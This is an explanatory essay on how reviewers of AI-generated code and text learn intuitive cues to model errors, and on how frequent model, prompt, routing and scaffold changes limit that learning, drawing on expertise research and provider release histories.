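# Frequent model updates and learning to spot AI errors by intuition

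## How reviewers come to recognise errors, and what that requires

AI systems write computer code, legal drafts, medical notes and much else that a person checks before anyone relies on it. That person, the *reviewer*, decides whether to accept the output. Reviewers seldom have time to verify everything from scratch, and many come to rely on a sense of where a system tends to go wrong, slowing down at some kinds of output and skimming others. Psychologists have studied this sort of intuition for decades in chess players, nurses and firefighters, and they broadly agree that acquiring it requires, among other things, regularities that last long enough to learn. The regularities in an AI system's errors may not last that long, because makers replace or alter their systems every few weeks or months.

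No study seems to have followed the same reviewers through successive versions of a language model, the kind of AI system that produces text and code. The evidence on how such reviewers fare is therefore indirect and comes from research on human intuition, laboratory experiments in which an AI partner changed partway through, and measurements of the systems themselves.

A reviewer learns about a model together with its *scaffold*, the software that supplies the model's instructions, tools and memory (many papers call it a "harness"). A *version* is one fixed state of a model, which lasts until the provider releases the next. Any combination of model and scaffold has an *error boundary*, the line between the inputs it handles correctly and those on which it errs. Nobody can see this boundary directly, so reviewers guess where it lies from *cues*, which are features of a task or output that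 they take as signs of error. *Cue validity* is how much more likely an output with the cue is to be wrong than one without it.

In an invented example, a reviewer checks patches (small changes to a program's code) written by an AI system. The reviewer has learned that patches touching time zones are wrong 20% of the time and all other patches 5% of the time. In a batch of 1,000 patches, 100 touch time zones and 20 of those are wrong, while 45 of the other 900 are wrong. A tenth of the patches therefore contains almost a third of the errors. If the reviewer can read only 100 patches closely, choosing the time-zone ones gives them a chance to catch 20 errors, compared with six or seven in 100 patches picked at random. The cue is still only a rough guide, because 80 of the 100 time-zone patches are fine and most of the errors are in other patches.

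### Intuition as recognition

Reviewers often feel that a patch looks wrong before they can say why. Herbert Simon, a founder of both AI and cognitive psychology, explained such intuitions in 1992. A cue in the situation calls up knowledge that the expert has stored from earlier cases, and that knowledge contains the answer. "Intuition is nothing more and nothing less than recognition," Simon wrote. On this view, a nurse who senses that an infant is gravely ill is doing the same kind of thing as someone who notices that a friend looks tired.

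The best-known statement of when such recognition deserves trust is *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009). The two psychologists had expected to disagree, because Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career on experiments in which intuition failed and Gary Klein had studied professionals whose intuition succeeded. They reported that they agreed on most of the substance, including Simon's definition.

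In Klein's own work with fire commanders, the commanders usually thought of only one option under time pressure, although he and two colleagues had guessed that they would compare two. The commanders drew this first hunch from patterns they had built up over more than a decade, then deliberately checked it by imagining how it would play out. If it had a flaw they adjusted it, and if they could not, they moved on to the next most plausible option. A sensible reviewer who recognised the time-zone cue would likewise take it as a reason to look harder at a patch before judging it.

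In the early 1990s, researchers interviewed neonatal intensive care nurses who could pick out infants with life-threatening infections before the blood tests came back positive. At first the nurses could not say how they did it. When the interviewers took them through particular incidents, they described a range of cues, some of which had not yet appeared in the medical literature. A few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults, so cues learned from one group of patients can mislead a nurse who applies them to another.

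It is normal that the nurses could not explain themselves. Larrick and Feiler (2015), in *Expertise in Decision Making*, a handbook review of the field, describe how beginners usually follow explicit rules slowly and with effort until repetition makes the steps automatic. A new reviewer might reason that a patch converts local times, that clocks change in spring, and that the conversion therefore needs checking. After enough such patches, the reviewer slows down to check without going through that reasoning. Recognition becomes faster, but experts lose sight of the steps they are taking, which presumably makes an outdated cue harder to find and discard.

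### Valid cues and the chance to learn them

If intuition is recognition, there has to be something to recognise, and the person has to have had the opportunity to learn it. These are the two conditions Kahneman and Klein set out. They call an environment highly valid when there are "stable relationships" between identifiable cues and later events, or between cues and the outcomes of possible actions. A burning building very probably gives early signs that it is about to collapse, and an infant gives early signs of infection. But if public information could predict how a particular stock will do, traders would already have acted on it and the price would reflect it. Kahneman and Klein would therefore trust an experienced fire commander's feeling about a building, or an experienced nurse's about an infant, well before a trader's about a stock, however experienced the trader is.

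An environment can be valid even if its cues don't predict outcomes with certainty. Poker counts as highly valid because a skilled player gets better at spotting favourable bets, even though plenty of good bets lose. Similarly, the time-zone cue gives a false alarm four times in five, but a reviewer who follows it still finds about three times as many errors per patch read as one who picks patches at random.

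But people are at a disadvantage when cues are weak. Kahneman and Klein discuss a review of 136 studies, mostly in psychology and medicine, that compared the judgments of clinicians and other professionals with simple formulas. The formulas did better in 63 studies and the professionals in 8, with no difference in the other 65. Kahneman and Klein attribute this to the environment, arguing that when cues are faint and noisy, people miss some and apply others inconsistently, while a formula applies the same weights every time. When a cue is simple and strong, they expect people to find it, given enough experience and quick feedback. The time-zone cue falls somewhere in between, because it is easy to name but a reviewer would need to see many patches to tell the pattern from chance.

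The amount of practice people need varies widely. A common estimate for chess mastery is 10,000 hours, although Larrick and Feiler note that some players have become grandmasters in about 3,000. A child needs far less practice to learn to tell dogs from cats. People's experience also has to include situations like the one they are judging. Kahneman and Klein give the example of firefighters in a skyscraper whose structural supports have lost their heat shielding. Such a fire may well follow regular patterns, but the firefighters have never had the chance to learn them.

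Practice achieves little without feedback, which Kahneman and Klein say should be both rapid and unequivocal. Weather forecasters get such feedback because they make a prediction every day and know within 24 hours whether it rained. Larrick and Feiler report that when forecasters put the chance of rain at 90%, it rained 90% of the time. A clinical psychologist, by contrast, may never find out for certain whether a diagnosis was right. Code reviewers face both situations. They learn within minutes if a patch fails an automated test, but a patch that miscalculates one country's clock change may do no visible harm for half a year, and by then few people will connect the fault with the reviewer who let it through.

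Reviewers do not have to gather all this experience alone. Larrick and Feiler stress that medical students learn what thousands of earlier studies established before they meet patients. A team can likewise warn a newcomer about time zone errors on the first day. The newcomer still has to practise spotting them and get feedback on whether their guesses were right, and the team's advice is useful only while it remains true.

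### Wicked environments

Experience sometimes makes judgment worse. In the early twentieth century, a physician at a New York hospital became known for diagnosing typhoid before the symptoms were plain. The physician felt patients' tongues, moving from one to the next with unwashed hands, and the forecasts came true because this spread the disease. The psychologist Robin Hogarth used this story in 2001 to introduce the idea of a *wicked* learning environment, in which feedback is poor, misleading or missing. In a *kind* environment, feedback is accurate, plentiful and tied to the judgment a person made.

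Many reviewers get one-sided feedback. Larrick and Feiler give the example of hiring managers, who see how the people they hired turn out but never see how the rejected candidates would have done, so they cannot tell whether the quality they select for predicts success. Something similar can happen with patches. A reviewer who reads time-zone patches line by line and skims the rest will find most of their bugs in the time-zone patches, partly because that is where the reviewer looks. Time-zone code would then seem more error-prone even if errors were spread evenly across all the code.

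A later refinement of Hogarth's idea applies more directly to systems that change. In *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments*, Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer (2015) distinguish the setting where a person learns from the target setting where they apply the lesson. The environment is kind when the two match. A noisy cue can still belong to a kind environment, because random error does not break the match, but systematic differences do, and a larger sample may not help. In one example, a personnel manager has learned from past applicants how well a test predicts job performance. The local university then lowers its admission standards, and the strongest candidates disappear from the pool. The manager is not told and keeps interpreting the scores as before.

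A new model version is closely parallel to the new applicants, because the reviewer learns on one version and judges the next. Hogarth and colleagues add that people commonly assume the setting they learned in matches the one they are judging, since the assumption is simple and it is often unclear how to correct for a mismatch. They treat environments that change over time as wicked unless the change can itself be learned from experience, as the seasonal cycle in weather can. If model updates shifted errors in some regular direction, reviewers could perhaps learn it. The scheme is a classification, not an experimental result, so it can't be used to estimate how much accuracy reviewers would lose after a given change.

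### Changing material and uneven skill

Evidence from whole occupations also supports this. *Competence in experts* (Shanteau, 1992) proposed that some researchers kept finding brilliant experts and others poor ones because they had studied different kinds of work. Cognitive scientists had looked mainly at static domains such as physics, while researchers on judgment had looked mainly at behavioural ones such as clinical psychology. In Kahneman and Klein's summary of the review, livestock judges, astronomers, accountants and grain inspectors showed real expertise, while stockbrokers, psychiatrists, college admissions officers and intelligence analysts performed poorly despite their experience. Material that does not change was one of the features associated with good performance.

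Shanteau's list included predictable outcomes, ample experience and good feedback as well as stability, and these conditions tend to occur together. A grain inspector has all of them, while a psychiatrist has few. A comparison across professions therefore cannot show how much stability contributes by itself. It is also not clear where a reviewer of AI output belongs in that comparison. The patch under review is as static as a sample of grain, but the system that produces the patches changes. The reviewer is more like a grain inspector whose suppliers switch to a new crop every few months, sometimes without notice.

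Three professions (nurses, physicians and auditors) appeared on both of Shanteau's lists, because their members were expert in some of their tasks and not in others. Kahneman and Klein call this *fractionated expertise* and think it is the rule. An auditor may be good with hard figures such as unpaid invoices and much weaker at sensing fraud. Weather forecasters predict temperature better than hail. Larrick and Feiler point out that a financial analyst can become expert at valuing a company's stock but hardly at predicting changes in its price. Similarly, a reviewer could be good at spotting time-zone errors but have no particular skill with faulty security checks, or know one version's typical errors well and the next one's barely at all.

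The two psychologists drew different lessons from this unevenness. Klein was thinking of professionals who notice when a case is unusual, such as a physician who realises that a set of symptoms fits no familiar category and starts a deliberate search. Reviewers with that ability might notice that a new version behaves oddly, but only if there is something odd to see. A new version could write in the same style as the old one while making errors in different places. Kahneman worried more about people whose confidence in tasks they have mastered extends to tasks they have not.

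That kind of confidence is no guide to accuracy. Kahneman learned this early, while assessing candidates for officer training in the Israeli army. The interviews and field tests gave him a strong sense of knowing how each candidate would turn out. Statistics from the training school showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value, but the feeling persisted. Such overconfidence is widespread. Larrick and Feiler report that people who say they are 90% confident of a prediction are typically right about 70% of the time. Rain forecasters avoid this overconfidence, but they have good cues and prompt feedback, so confidence is most informative where both conditions already hold.

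According to Kahneman and Klein, confidence often depends on how well pieces of information fit together, whatever their quality. A reviewer's memories of time-zone bugs can fit together well even if the current version no longer makes those bugs. It is safer to judge an intuition by the environment and the person's history of learning in it than by how confident the person feels. For someone reviewing patches from a system that keeps changing, that means asking whether the link between time zones and errors is stable, and whether the reviewer sees enough patches with known outcomes before it changes.

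## What changes in a deployed AI system, and how often

How long a cue stays useful depends on how often somebody changes the system that produces the patches. A new model is the most visible change, but the model's instructions, its settings, the tools it can use and the software that chooses which model handles a request can all change separately. Different people control them, and the reviewer may hear about a change late or not at all.

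### The parts that can change

Providers such as OpenAI and Google decide when to release new models and normally announce them. Whether a reviewer's tool switches to a new model depends on how the tool specifies its model. Most software uses a model through the provider's API, an interface that lets one program call another, and each call includes a model name. Some of these names are aliases for the newest version. OpenAI's *Changelog* records four successive versions behind one alias, chat-latest, between late May and early October 2026. Google pointed its gemini-flash-latest alias at Gemini 3.5 Flash on the day that model came out. A tool that uses an alias gets a new model without anyone editing the tool, and its users find out only if they follow the provider's notes or the tool's maker tells them.

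The *system prompt* is a set of standing instructions that the model receives with each request and that users normally don't see. The provider writes it for its own chat product, while a company that builds on the API usually writes its own. OpenAI changed the system prompt for GPT-5.2 Instant in ChatGPT in January 2026 to make the model more conversational, according to its *Model Release Notes*. A firm may reword the prompt of its in-house drafting tool without telling anyone.

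Many models work through a problem before they answer, and a *reasoning effort* or thinking-time setting controls how much of this they do. The provider chooses the default, which users and developers can often override. OpenAI says it adjusts the defaults in ChatGPT from time to time as it experiments with balancing quality and speed. It also warns that thinking time is not directly comparable across models, so a reviewer who has found one model dependable at a given setting can't assume that its successor will be dependable at a setting with the same label.

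With automatic *routing*, the model that answers can differ from one message to the next. GPT-5 came to ChatGPT in August 2025 as a system that switched between quick and slower models. OpenAI first routed conversations showing signs of acute distress to its slower reasoning models, then in October began sending many of them to an updated GPT-5 Instant. Users could ask ChatGPT which model was active. In March 2026, OpenAI made a smaller model, GPT-5.4 mini, the fallback for paying users who reached their limit on GPT-5.4 Thinking. A reviewer who reached that limit could check the work of two models in one afternoon after learning the errors of only one.

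Tools and memory belong to the scaffold, and either the provider or the company deploying the system can change them. In September 2026 Google replaced its Antigravity agent, a system that writes code and manages files by itself. The old version rewrote a whole file to make an edit, whereas the new one replaces a range of lines. This could plausibly change which errors appear, since a full rewrite can accidentally delete a function and a line replacement can overwrite the wrong lines. Google told developers about the new tools and gave them 18 days before it shut the old version down.

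Changes to an agent's memory can be harder to see. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* describe a memory store that lets the company running an agent delete stored memories and choose which topics the agent remembers. Someone reviewing the agent's work has no obvious way to know that the company has made these changes.

Some scaffolds also update themselves. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows a coding session that ends with a notice that the scaffold had installed an update without the user's intervention. The paper reports that people who notice worse results after such updates usually blame the model. Someone who does that may discard cues that still hold for the model and miss what has changed in the scaffold.

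### Release intervals

New models are the easiest of these changes to count. The table below covers three product lines: Gemini Flash, Google's faster and cheaper models; Claude Opus, one of Anthropic's more capable lines; and Sol, which OpenAI introduced in July 2026.

The Gemini dates come from Google and its business computing service, Google Cloud. Gemini 4 Hydrogen lacks the Flash name, but it appears in the table as the successor to 3.8 Flash because Google Cloud explains how to move from one to the other. The Sol dates come from OpenAI, except the last, which comes from Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, a collection of OpenAI's announcements.

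Anthropic's *Model deprecations* gives the earliest date each current model could be retired. It does not list release dates, but the earliest retirement date appears to be one year after release. For example, Claude Fable 5.2 will stay until at least 9 November 2027, and Google Cloud began offering it on 9 November 2026. For the two oldest Opus models, the table uses the date in the model's identifier, which can be a few weeks earlier than the release.

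| Product line | Version | Date | Days since previous version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Flash | 2.5 Flash | 17 June 2025 | – |
| Gemini Flash | 3 Flash (preview) | 17 December 2025 | 183 |
| Gemini Flash | 3.5 Flash | 19 May 2026 | 153 |
| Gemini Flash | 3.6 Flash | 21 July 2026 | 63 |
| Gemini Flash | 3.7 Flash | 13 August 2026 | 23 |
| Gemini Flash | 3.8 Flash | 2 September 2026 | 20 |
| Gemini Flash | Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 12 November 2026 | 71 |
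| Claude Opus | Opus 4.1 | 5 August 2025 | – |
| Claude Opus | Opus 4.5 | 1 November 2025 | 88 |
| Claude Opus | Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | 96 |
| Claude Opus | Opus 4.7 | 16 April 2026 | 70 |
| Claude Opus | Opus 4.8 | 28 May 2026 | 42 |
| Claude Opus | Opus 5 | 24 July 2026 | 57 |
| Claude Opus | Opus 5.5 | 22 September 2026 | 60 |
| Sol | GPT-5.6 Sol | 9 July 2026 | – |
| Sol | GPT-6 Sol | 22 September 2026 | 75 |
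| Sol | GPT-6.1 Sol | 29 September 2026 | 7 |
| Sol | GPT-6.2 Sol | 18 November 2026 | 50 |

The median interval is 67 days for Gemini Flash, 65 for Claude Opus and 50 for Sol, although the Sol figure is based on only three intervals. OpenAI's models were also changing quickly before Sol. According to a history of the GPT-5 series by the technology news site 9to5Mac, OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, GPT-5.1 in November and GPT-5.2 in December.

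About two months is therefore typical, but the intervals vary widely. A reviewer who always moved to the newest Flash model on its first day would have had six months with 2.5, 23 days with 3.6 and 20 days with 3.7. Opus's intervals have varied less, and none in the table is shorter than six weeks.

These figures understate how often a system changes, because a model can change and keep its name. OpenAI made four announced changes to ChatGPT's Instant models in under eight weeks in early 2026. It altered the personality prompt of GPT-5.2 Instant on 22 January, updated the model's style on 10 February, introduced GPT-5.3 Instant on 3 March, and adjusted the new model's tone on 16 March. Only the 3 March change brought a new version number. Scaffolds can change even faster, with some projects publishing several releases a week.

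### How long old versions remain available

After a new version is released, a company can often keep using the old one for a year or more by continuing to request that specific version, but this depends heavily on the provider and the product.

Claude models have tended to last about a year. Anthropic says it has historically announced the retirement of most of them around that age, giving customers at least 60 days' notice. Claude Opus 4.1, for example, has the date 5 August 2025 in its identifier, and Anthropic retired it on 5 August 2026.

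OpenAI's *Deprecations* promises at least six months' notice before generally available models are retired from the API and three months for specialised variants, while preview models may get as little as two weeks. The original GPT-5 is due to leave the API on 11 December 2026, sixteen months after its launch, but OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT in February 2026, after six months. When GPT-5.1 left ChatGPT a month later, conversations that had begun with it continued automatically on newer models, so a reviewer who returned to a half-finished job could have been checking a different model's work.

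Google has sometimes replaced models much faster. It released Gemini 3.7 Flash on 13 August 2026 and began sending API requests for that model to 3.8 Flash 56 days later, on 8 October. Gemini 3.5 Flash lasted 142 days before its requests went to 3.6. Requests for Gemini 4 Argon, which came out on 13 October, are due to start going to Gemini 4 Carbon on 15 December, according to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*. Carbon can spend longer reasoning about complex tasks, so slower answers may be the only sign of the switch that a reviewer sees.

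Plans can also change at short notice. On 18 September 2026 Google said that its Gemini 2.5 models were not deprecated and would stay available until further notice. By 2 November it had deprecated two of them, and on 1 December it began redirecting requests for them, according to Releasebot. Requests for 2.5 Pro now go to 3.8 Flash, a model from a different product line. Availability also depends on where a customer buys access. In mid-November Google Cloud still listed 3.5 Flash and 3.7 Flash as supported by one of its services, weeks after the other API had stopped serving them.

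Redirecting requests is convenient for developers because their software can keep working, but for reviewers it is arguably worse than an abrupt shutdown. A request for a retired Claude model fails, so somebody has to choose a replacement and has a reason to tell the people who use it. When a request is redirected, a reviewer may be as uninformed as the personnel manager Hogarth and colleagues describe. Anthropic and OpenAI email notices to customers who use a model through their APIs, but these may not reach reviewers, because in a large organisation the recipient may never have met the people checking the output.

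### Changes under the same name

A system's behaviour can change while its name stays the same, as it did in two incidents in 2026. In the first, OpenAI reduced how long GPT-5.2 Thinking reasoned before answering in ChatGPT. OpenAI says it lowered the Standard and Light settings on 10 January because users preferred faster responses. It says it also lowered Extended, a setting for people who want more reasoning, by mistake. The company made another small cut to Standard on 3 February and restored Extended the next day.

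For 25 days, then, people who chose Extended got less reasoning than before under the same label. OpenAI did not announce the change in its January release notes and explained it there only on 4 February. It gave no figures for the effect on accuracy, so it is unclear how many more errors a reviewer would have encountered. But a reviewer who had learned to skim Extended answers and check Light ones had no reason to reconsider that habit during those weeks.

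The second incident involved a bug in image encoding, the step that prepares images for a model. It degraded image understanding in GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which OpenAI released on 22 September 2026. Three days later, OpenAI announced that it had fixed the bug and advised customers who used images to rerun their evaluations and retry affected work. Anyone who had spent those three days learning how the models misread screenshots had partly been learning the effects of the bug. OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol four days after the fix.

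In both cases the company eventually said what had changed, but companies do not always do this. When OpenAI updated GPT-4o in August 2024, it called the new version an improvement but declined to say exactly how it differed from the old one (Digital Trends, 2024). OpenAI also announced the update on social media only after the model had been in ChatGPT for several days.

### Changed behaviour and lost capability

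Users often take a change like this as a sign that a model has got worse, but they may be wrong. The best-known dispute about this dates from 2023. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, by Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou, compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 on the same tasks. In the paper's first edition, the model's accuracy at recognising prime numbers fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, and the share of its programs that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%.

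Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor replied that the paper had shown a change in behaviour, not a loss of capability. All the numbers in the test were prime. When the two tried composite numbers, they found that the March version called almost everything prime and the June version called almost everything composite, so neither could really tell the difference. In the programming test, the June version had started to put formatting marks around its code, and the test counted this as a failure without checking whether the code was correct.

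The reply's argument that the model had not become worse at the task is persuasive, but the change would still have mattered to a reviewer. In March, nearly all the model's errors came from calling composite numbers prime, and in June nearly all came from calling primes composite. A reviewer who had learned from the March version to doubt the answer "prime" and trust the answer "composite" would have accepted almost every error the June version made.

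Overall accuracy can hide smaller shifts in which answers a model gets right. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) had successive models grade how relevant passages were to search queries. Newer versions sometimes misjudged passages that older ones had judged correctly, even when their overall agreement with human graders rose.

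A change in style can weaken a cue even if the model's errors stay the same. OpenAI said that GPT-5.3 Instant would use fewer unnecessary caveats. In an invented example, a reviewer treats caveats as a sign that a patch may be wrong. The old version attaches a caveat to 100 of 1,000 patches, and 30 of those are wrong, as are 50 of the other 900. An update then makes the model add fewer caveats but leaves the patches themselves unchanged. Only 20 patches now carry a caveat, and 6 of them are wrong, so caveats flag 6 of the 80 wrong patches, down from 30.

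A reviewer who reads only the patches with caveats, and finds every error in them, used to catch 30 of the 80 faulty patches and now catches 6. The reviewer couldn't tell this from the 20 patches that now have caveats, because 30% of them are wrong, just as before. The other 74 faulty patches are among those the reviewer has learned to skim, and the output as a whole now looks more confident.

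## How many failures a reviewer sees before the next version

Reviewers learn a cue from the outputs that carry it, and only from those whose correctness they later find out. Four numbers determine how many such cases one version provides:

*cases to learn from = outputs reviewed per day × working days the version lasts × share with the cue × share whose correctness becomes known*

In the invented time-zone example, 10% of patches touch time zones, and 20% of those are wrong, compared with 5% of the others. A reviewer who reads 15 patches a day and works with one version for 60 working days sees 900 patches, 90 of which touch time zones. Suppose the reviewer eventually learns the outcome of half of those 90 from a failed test, a bug report or a colleague. That gives the reviewer 45 cases to learn from, about nine of which are failures.

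Sixty working days is 12 weeks, but the typical interval between releases is closer to two months. A reviewer would see 34 cases in nine weeks and 11 in three weeks, which is about how long Gemini 3.6 Flash was the newest model in its line.

### Telling a pattern from chance

Whether 45 cases are enough depends on how easily luck could produce the same number of failures. Suppose the reviewer knows that ordinary patches fail 5% of the time and wants to know whether time-zone patches fail more often. Statisticians commonly accept a 5% risk of seeing a pattern that isn't there and ask for an 80% chance of detecting one that is. To detect a 20% failure rate by those standards, the reviewer needs 27 cases, with four or more failures counting as a pattern (an exact one-sided binomial test). Ordinary patches would produce that many failures 4% of the time, and patches with a 20% failure rate would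 do so 82% of the time. The reviewer would collect 27 cases in 36 working days, so a version that lasts two months is long enough.

Suppose a better model makes a fifth as many errors, so that 4% of time-zone patches and 1% of the rest are wrong. Time-zone patches are still four times as likely to be wrong, but the reviewer now needs about 144 cases by the approximation, or 137 by the exact test. Seeing that many cases takes just over three versions, even if each version lasts 12 weeks.

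The table shows how likely the reviewer is to detect the pattern within one version, using the same exact test.

| Work reviewed | Error rate with the cue and without | Cases to learn from | Expected failures among them | Chance of detecting the pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 patches a day for 12 weeks | 20% and 5% | 45 | 9 | 91% |
| 15 patches a day for 9 weeks | 20% and 5% | 34 | 7 | 84% |
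| 15 patches a day for 3 weeks | 20% and 5% | 11 | 2 | 38% |
| 15 patches a day for 12 weeks | 4% and 1% | 45 | 2 | 27% |
| One long agent run a day for 12 weeks | 20% and 5% | 3 | 0.6 | 10% |

The last row describes someone who reviews one large piece of work each day, such as a new feature that an AI agent has built by itself. Only three runs in 12 weeks would both touch time zones and have a known outcome, and there is a 51% chance that all three would be fine. This reviewer would also have a poor idea of the normal error rate, because only about 27 of the other runs would have known outcomes, and one or two of those would be failures. The patch reviewer would have 405 such cases, so it is more reasonable to assume they know the normal rate.

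These figures are for a reviewer who already suspects time zones. Someone with no particular suspicion might watch 20 features, such as the length of the patch, the age of the file or whether the code handles dates. Even if none of the 20 were related to errors, testing each one at the 5% level would produce one false pattern on average. To keep the overall risk of a false pattern at 5%, the reviewer would have to test each feature much more strictly. If time zones were among the 20 features, the reviewer would then need 56 time-zone cases instead of 27, which is more than the 45 that a 12-week version provides.

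### Fewer failures, longer tasks and late discoveries

It is therefore harder to learn to spot the errors of better models. This matters less because there are also fewer errors to catch. At the lower error rates, 900 patches would contain about 12 errors instead of 58 or 59. But in work where one missed error has very serious consequences, the reviewer still needs to know where the remaining errors are, and has far fewer examples to learn from.

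A small sample can also mislead a reviewer about rare failures. In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, Hertwig, Barron and colleagues distinguish choices people make from a description of the risks, such as the leaflet in a medicine packet, from choices they make from experience alone, such as crossing a busy street. Reviewers mostly rely on experience, since they have no description of how often the current version gets time zones wrong. If the rate is 4%, there is a 66% chance that the first ten time-zone cases will all be fine and a 16% chance that all 45 will be. A reviewer who saw no failures could reasonably conclude that the current version has no problem with time zones.

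Experimental evidence also suggests that people are slower to notice a decline in a more reliable system. *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids* reanalysed data from 60 people who used an automated aid that could become less reliable without warning. The aid started at 75% or 90% reliability and either stayed there or dropped by 5% or 10%. The analysis estimated how large a drop had to be for half the participants to report a failure. That threshold fell as people watched more trials, up to 100, but from the middle of the session onwards it stayed higher for the aid that started at 90%.

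Longer tasks reduce the first number in the formula. A reviewer could make up for this by treating each step of a long run as a separate case, since an agent that edits 40 files has 40 opportunities to go wrong, but only if the reviewer learns which steps were right. A test of the whole run gives one outcome, and when the run fails, someone has to trace the fault to a particular edit before anyone can connect it with time zones.

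Delay reduces the last number. If faults take 20 working days to come to light, a reviewer sees outcomes from only the first 40 days of a 60-day version before it is replaced, which means 30 time-zone cases instead of 45. If a version lasts three weeks, the reviewer sees none in that time. The clock-change bug that does no visible harm for half a year will typically surface about three versions later. By then the reviewer no longer checks the model that made it, so the bug is relevant only if the newer versions make the same mistake.

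Delays in discovering faults can also bias what a reviewer learns, because the faults that surface early are unrepresentative. If the model changes every two months, the reviewer will mostly learn cues for faults that automated tests would have caught anyway.

### Learning uncertain cues

The calculations so far assume a reviewer who forgets nothing and weighs every case correctly. Psychologists have tested how far people fall short of this, mainly by asking them to predict a number from a few cues and then showing them the answer. *Learning in a Probabilistic Environment* (Klayman, 1983) reviews 30 years of such experiments and concludes that people seem to be terrible at the task. In one experiment, three cues had sine-shaped relationships to the answer, and random variation accounted for 12% of the outcome. With perfect use of the cues, predictions would have correlated 0.94 with the true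 answers. After 200 trials with feedback, the average participant had reached 0.21.

In a 1980 review that Klayman quotes, the psychologist Berndt Brehmer concluded that even "massive amounts of practice" do not teach people the best strategy, because they lack a good way of thinking about chance. Participants in these experiments rejected correct hypotheses and often revived ones they had already rejected. A reviewer could similarly give up on the time-zone cue after four good patches in a row, although that happens 41% of the time when the error rate is 20%.

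People do much better when the relationships are simple. In another experiment that Klayman describes, two cues each had a straight-line relationship to the answer. The best possible correlation was 0.80, and participants exceeded 0.70 after 60 trials. The time-zone cue is similarly simple, because its presence makes an error more likely. A busy reviewer could also plausibly collect 60 cases from one version. But the experimenters told participants which cues to look at and gave them an answer on every trial.

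Klayman suspected that these experiments had left out the most important part of learning, finding the cues. So he built a computer display in which a point travelled in a straight line past geometric figures that could make it stop. Twelve students tried to predict where it would stop. Six cues mattered, but the display specified only two, the figure's size and shape. The students had to discover the other four, such as how close the point came to the figure. The figures also had conspicuous patterns, such as stripes, that made no difference.

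In *Cue Discovery in Probabilistic Environments* (Klayman, 1988), students improved gradually over about ten hours spread across seven days, mostly by adding valid cues one at a time. Most were still improving at the end. Six students wrote down hints for an imaginary newcomer each day, and the most common mistake in those hints was thinking that the patterns mattered. The students almost never said how strong a cue was, only which way it pointed. Klayman argued that discovering new cues is an important part of learning from experience.

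This result is more encouraging than Brehmer's conclusion, but the conditions were favourable. The students could design their own tests by placing any figure anywhere, and they saw each result immediately. Someone reviewing patches has to wait for the next time-zone patch to arrive. The rules of the display also stayed the same throughout the seven days. The study had only 12 participants, so it shows that people can discover hidden cues but gives little idea of how many reviewers would.

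### Learning where an AI system errs

*Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) reports the experiment closest to the reviewer's task, a test of which error boundaries people can learn. Participants in a computer game inspected objects on an assembly line with help from an AI called Marvin. For each object, they could accept Marvin's verdict or press a button to compute the right answer. Accepting a correct verdict earned 4 cents, accepting a wrong one cost 16 cents, and computing earned nothing. The researchers randomly generated the rule for which objects were defective, so participants could not use their own expertise and could score well only by learning when Marvin was wrong.

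Bansal and colleagues hired 25 online workers for each condition and discarded the results of the lowest-scoring quarter, to remove people who were not really trying. On average, the remaining workers got closer to the best possible score as they played. The paper describes one worker's game in detail, in which the AI, Marvin, was wrong about every small circle and right about everything else. The worker first learned to distrust small red circles, then made mistakes on small blue ones, and only later realised that colour was irrelevant. Most of the worker's mistakes came before round 45. The worker therefore needed dozens of rounds to learn a rule that had no exceptions and depended on two of only three features.

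Workers scored higher with simpler boundaries, such as when Marvin failed on one kind of object (red squares) rather than two (red squares and small circles). They scored lower when the objects had more visible features, because each failure then had more possible explanations. But for a given number of features, scores were higher when Marvin failed on a more narrowly defined kind of object, because more of its work was safe to accept.

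Randomness made learning much harder. The share of workers making the best choice still rose over time when Marvin was always right outside the faulty group and wrong 70% or 85% of the time inside it. But when Marvin was wrong 85% of the time inside the group and 15% outside it, the share stayed close to 50% and barely improved. Bansal (2021), in *Three Maxims for Developing Human-Centered AI for Decision Making*, also reports that scores fell much further when errors occurred both inside and outside the group.

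This result is discouraging for reviewers, because real errors nearly always occur on both sides. The time-zone cue is also far weaker than the one the workers failed to learn. By the exact test used earlier, four cases would be enough to tell an 85% error rate from a 15% one if the person already suspected the right feature.

However, the pay scheme may have exaggerated the difficulty. Marvin had a 15% error rate outside the faulty group, so accepting its verdict there earned only one cent more on average than pressing the button. Workers who had learned the boundary had little reason to act on it, and some may have sensibly decided to compute everything. The study is therefore stronger evidence that people make poor use of a noisy boundary than that they can't learn one.

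*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) also found that a little unreliability can prevent learning. Participants tried to predict an AI's decisions with the help of explanations, and had 20 practice trials with feedback. Their predictions rose above chance within the first several trials when all the explanations were correct, but never clearly exceeded chance when 85% were correct. People might have learned the noisier relationship with more practice, but a reviewer of long agent runs may see fewer than 20 cases before the version changes.

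People learn quickly when failures are frequent and the cue is strong. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) showed 200 people an AI's judgment of which colour had the most dots in a brief animation, along with a confidence score. Participants said whether they thought the AI was right and were immediately told whether it was. The colours actually had equal numbers of dots, so participants could beat chance only by learning what the confidence scores meant. Over 50 trials, the group whose AI gave sensible scores improved from 62% correct in the first ten trials to 86% in the last ten. Participants whose AI was systematically overconfident or underconfident did about as well by the end.

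A cue that pointed in an unexpected direction was much harder to learn. When high confidence meant that the AI was probably wrong, accuracy rose from 42% to 69%, and 44% of participants still scored no higher than 60% late in the experiment, compared with fewer than 15% in the other conditions. According to a model that Li and Steyvers fitted to the answers, the people who failed to learn the pattern ended up more or less ignoring the confidence scores instead of reading them in reverse. A reviewer could have similar trouble with a system whose most polished patches were the most likely to be wrong.

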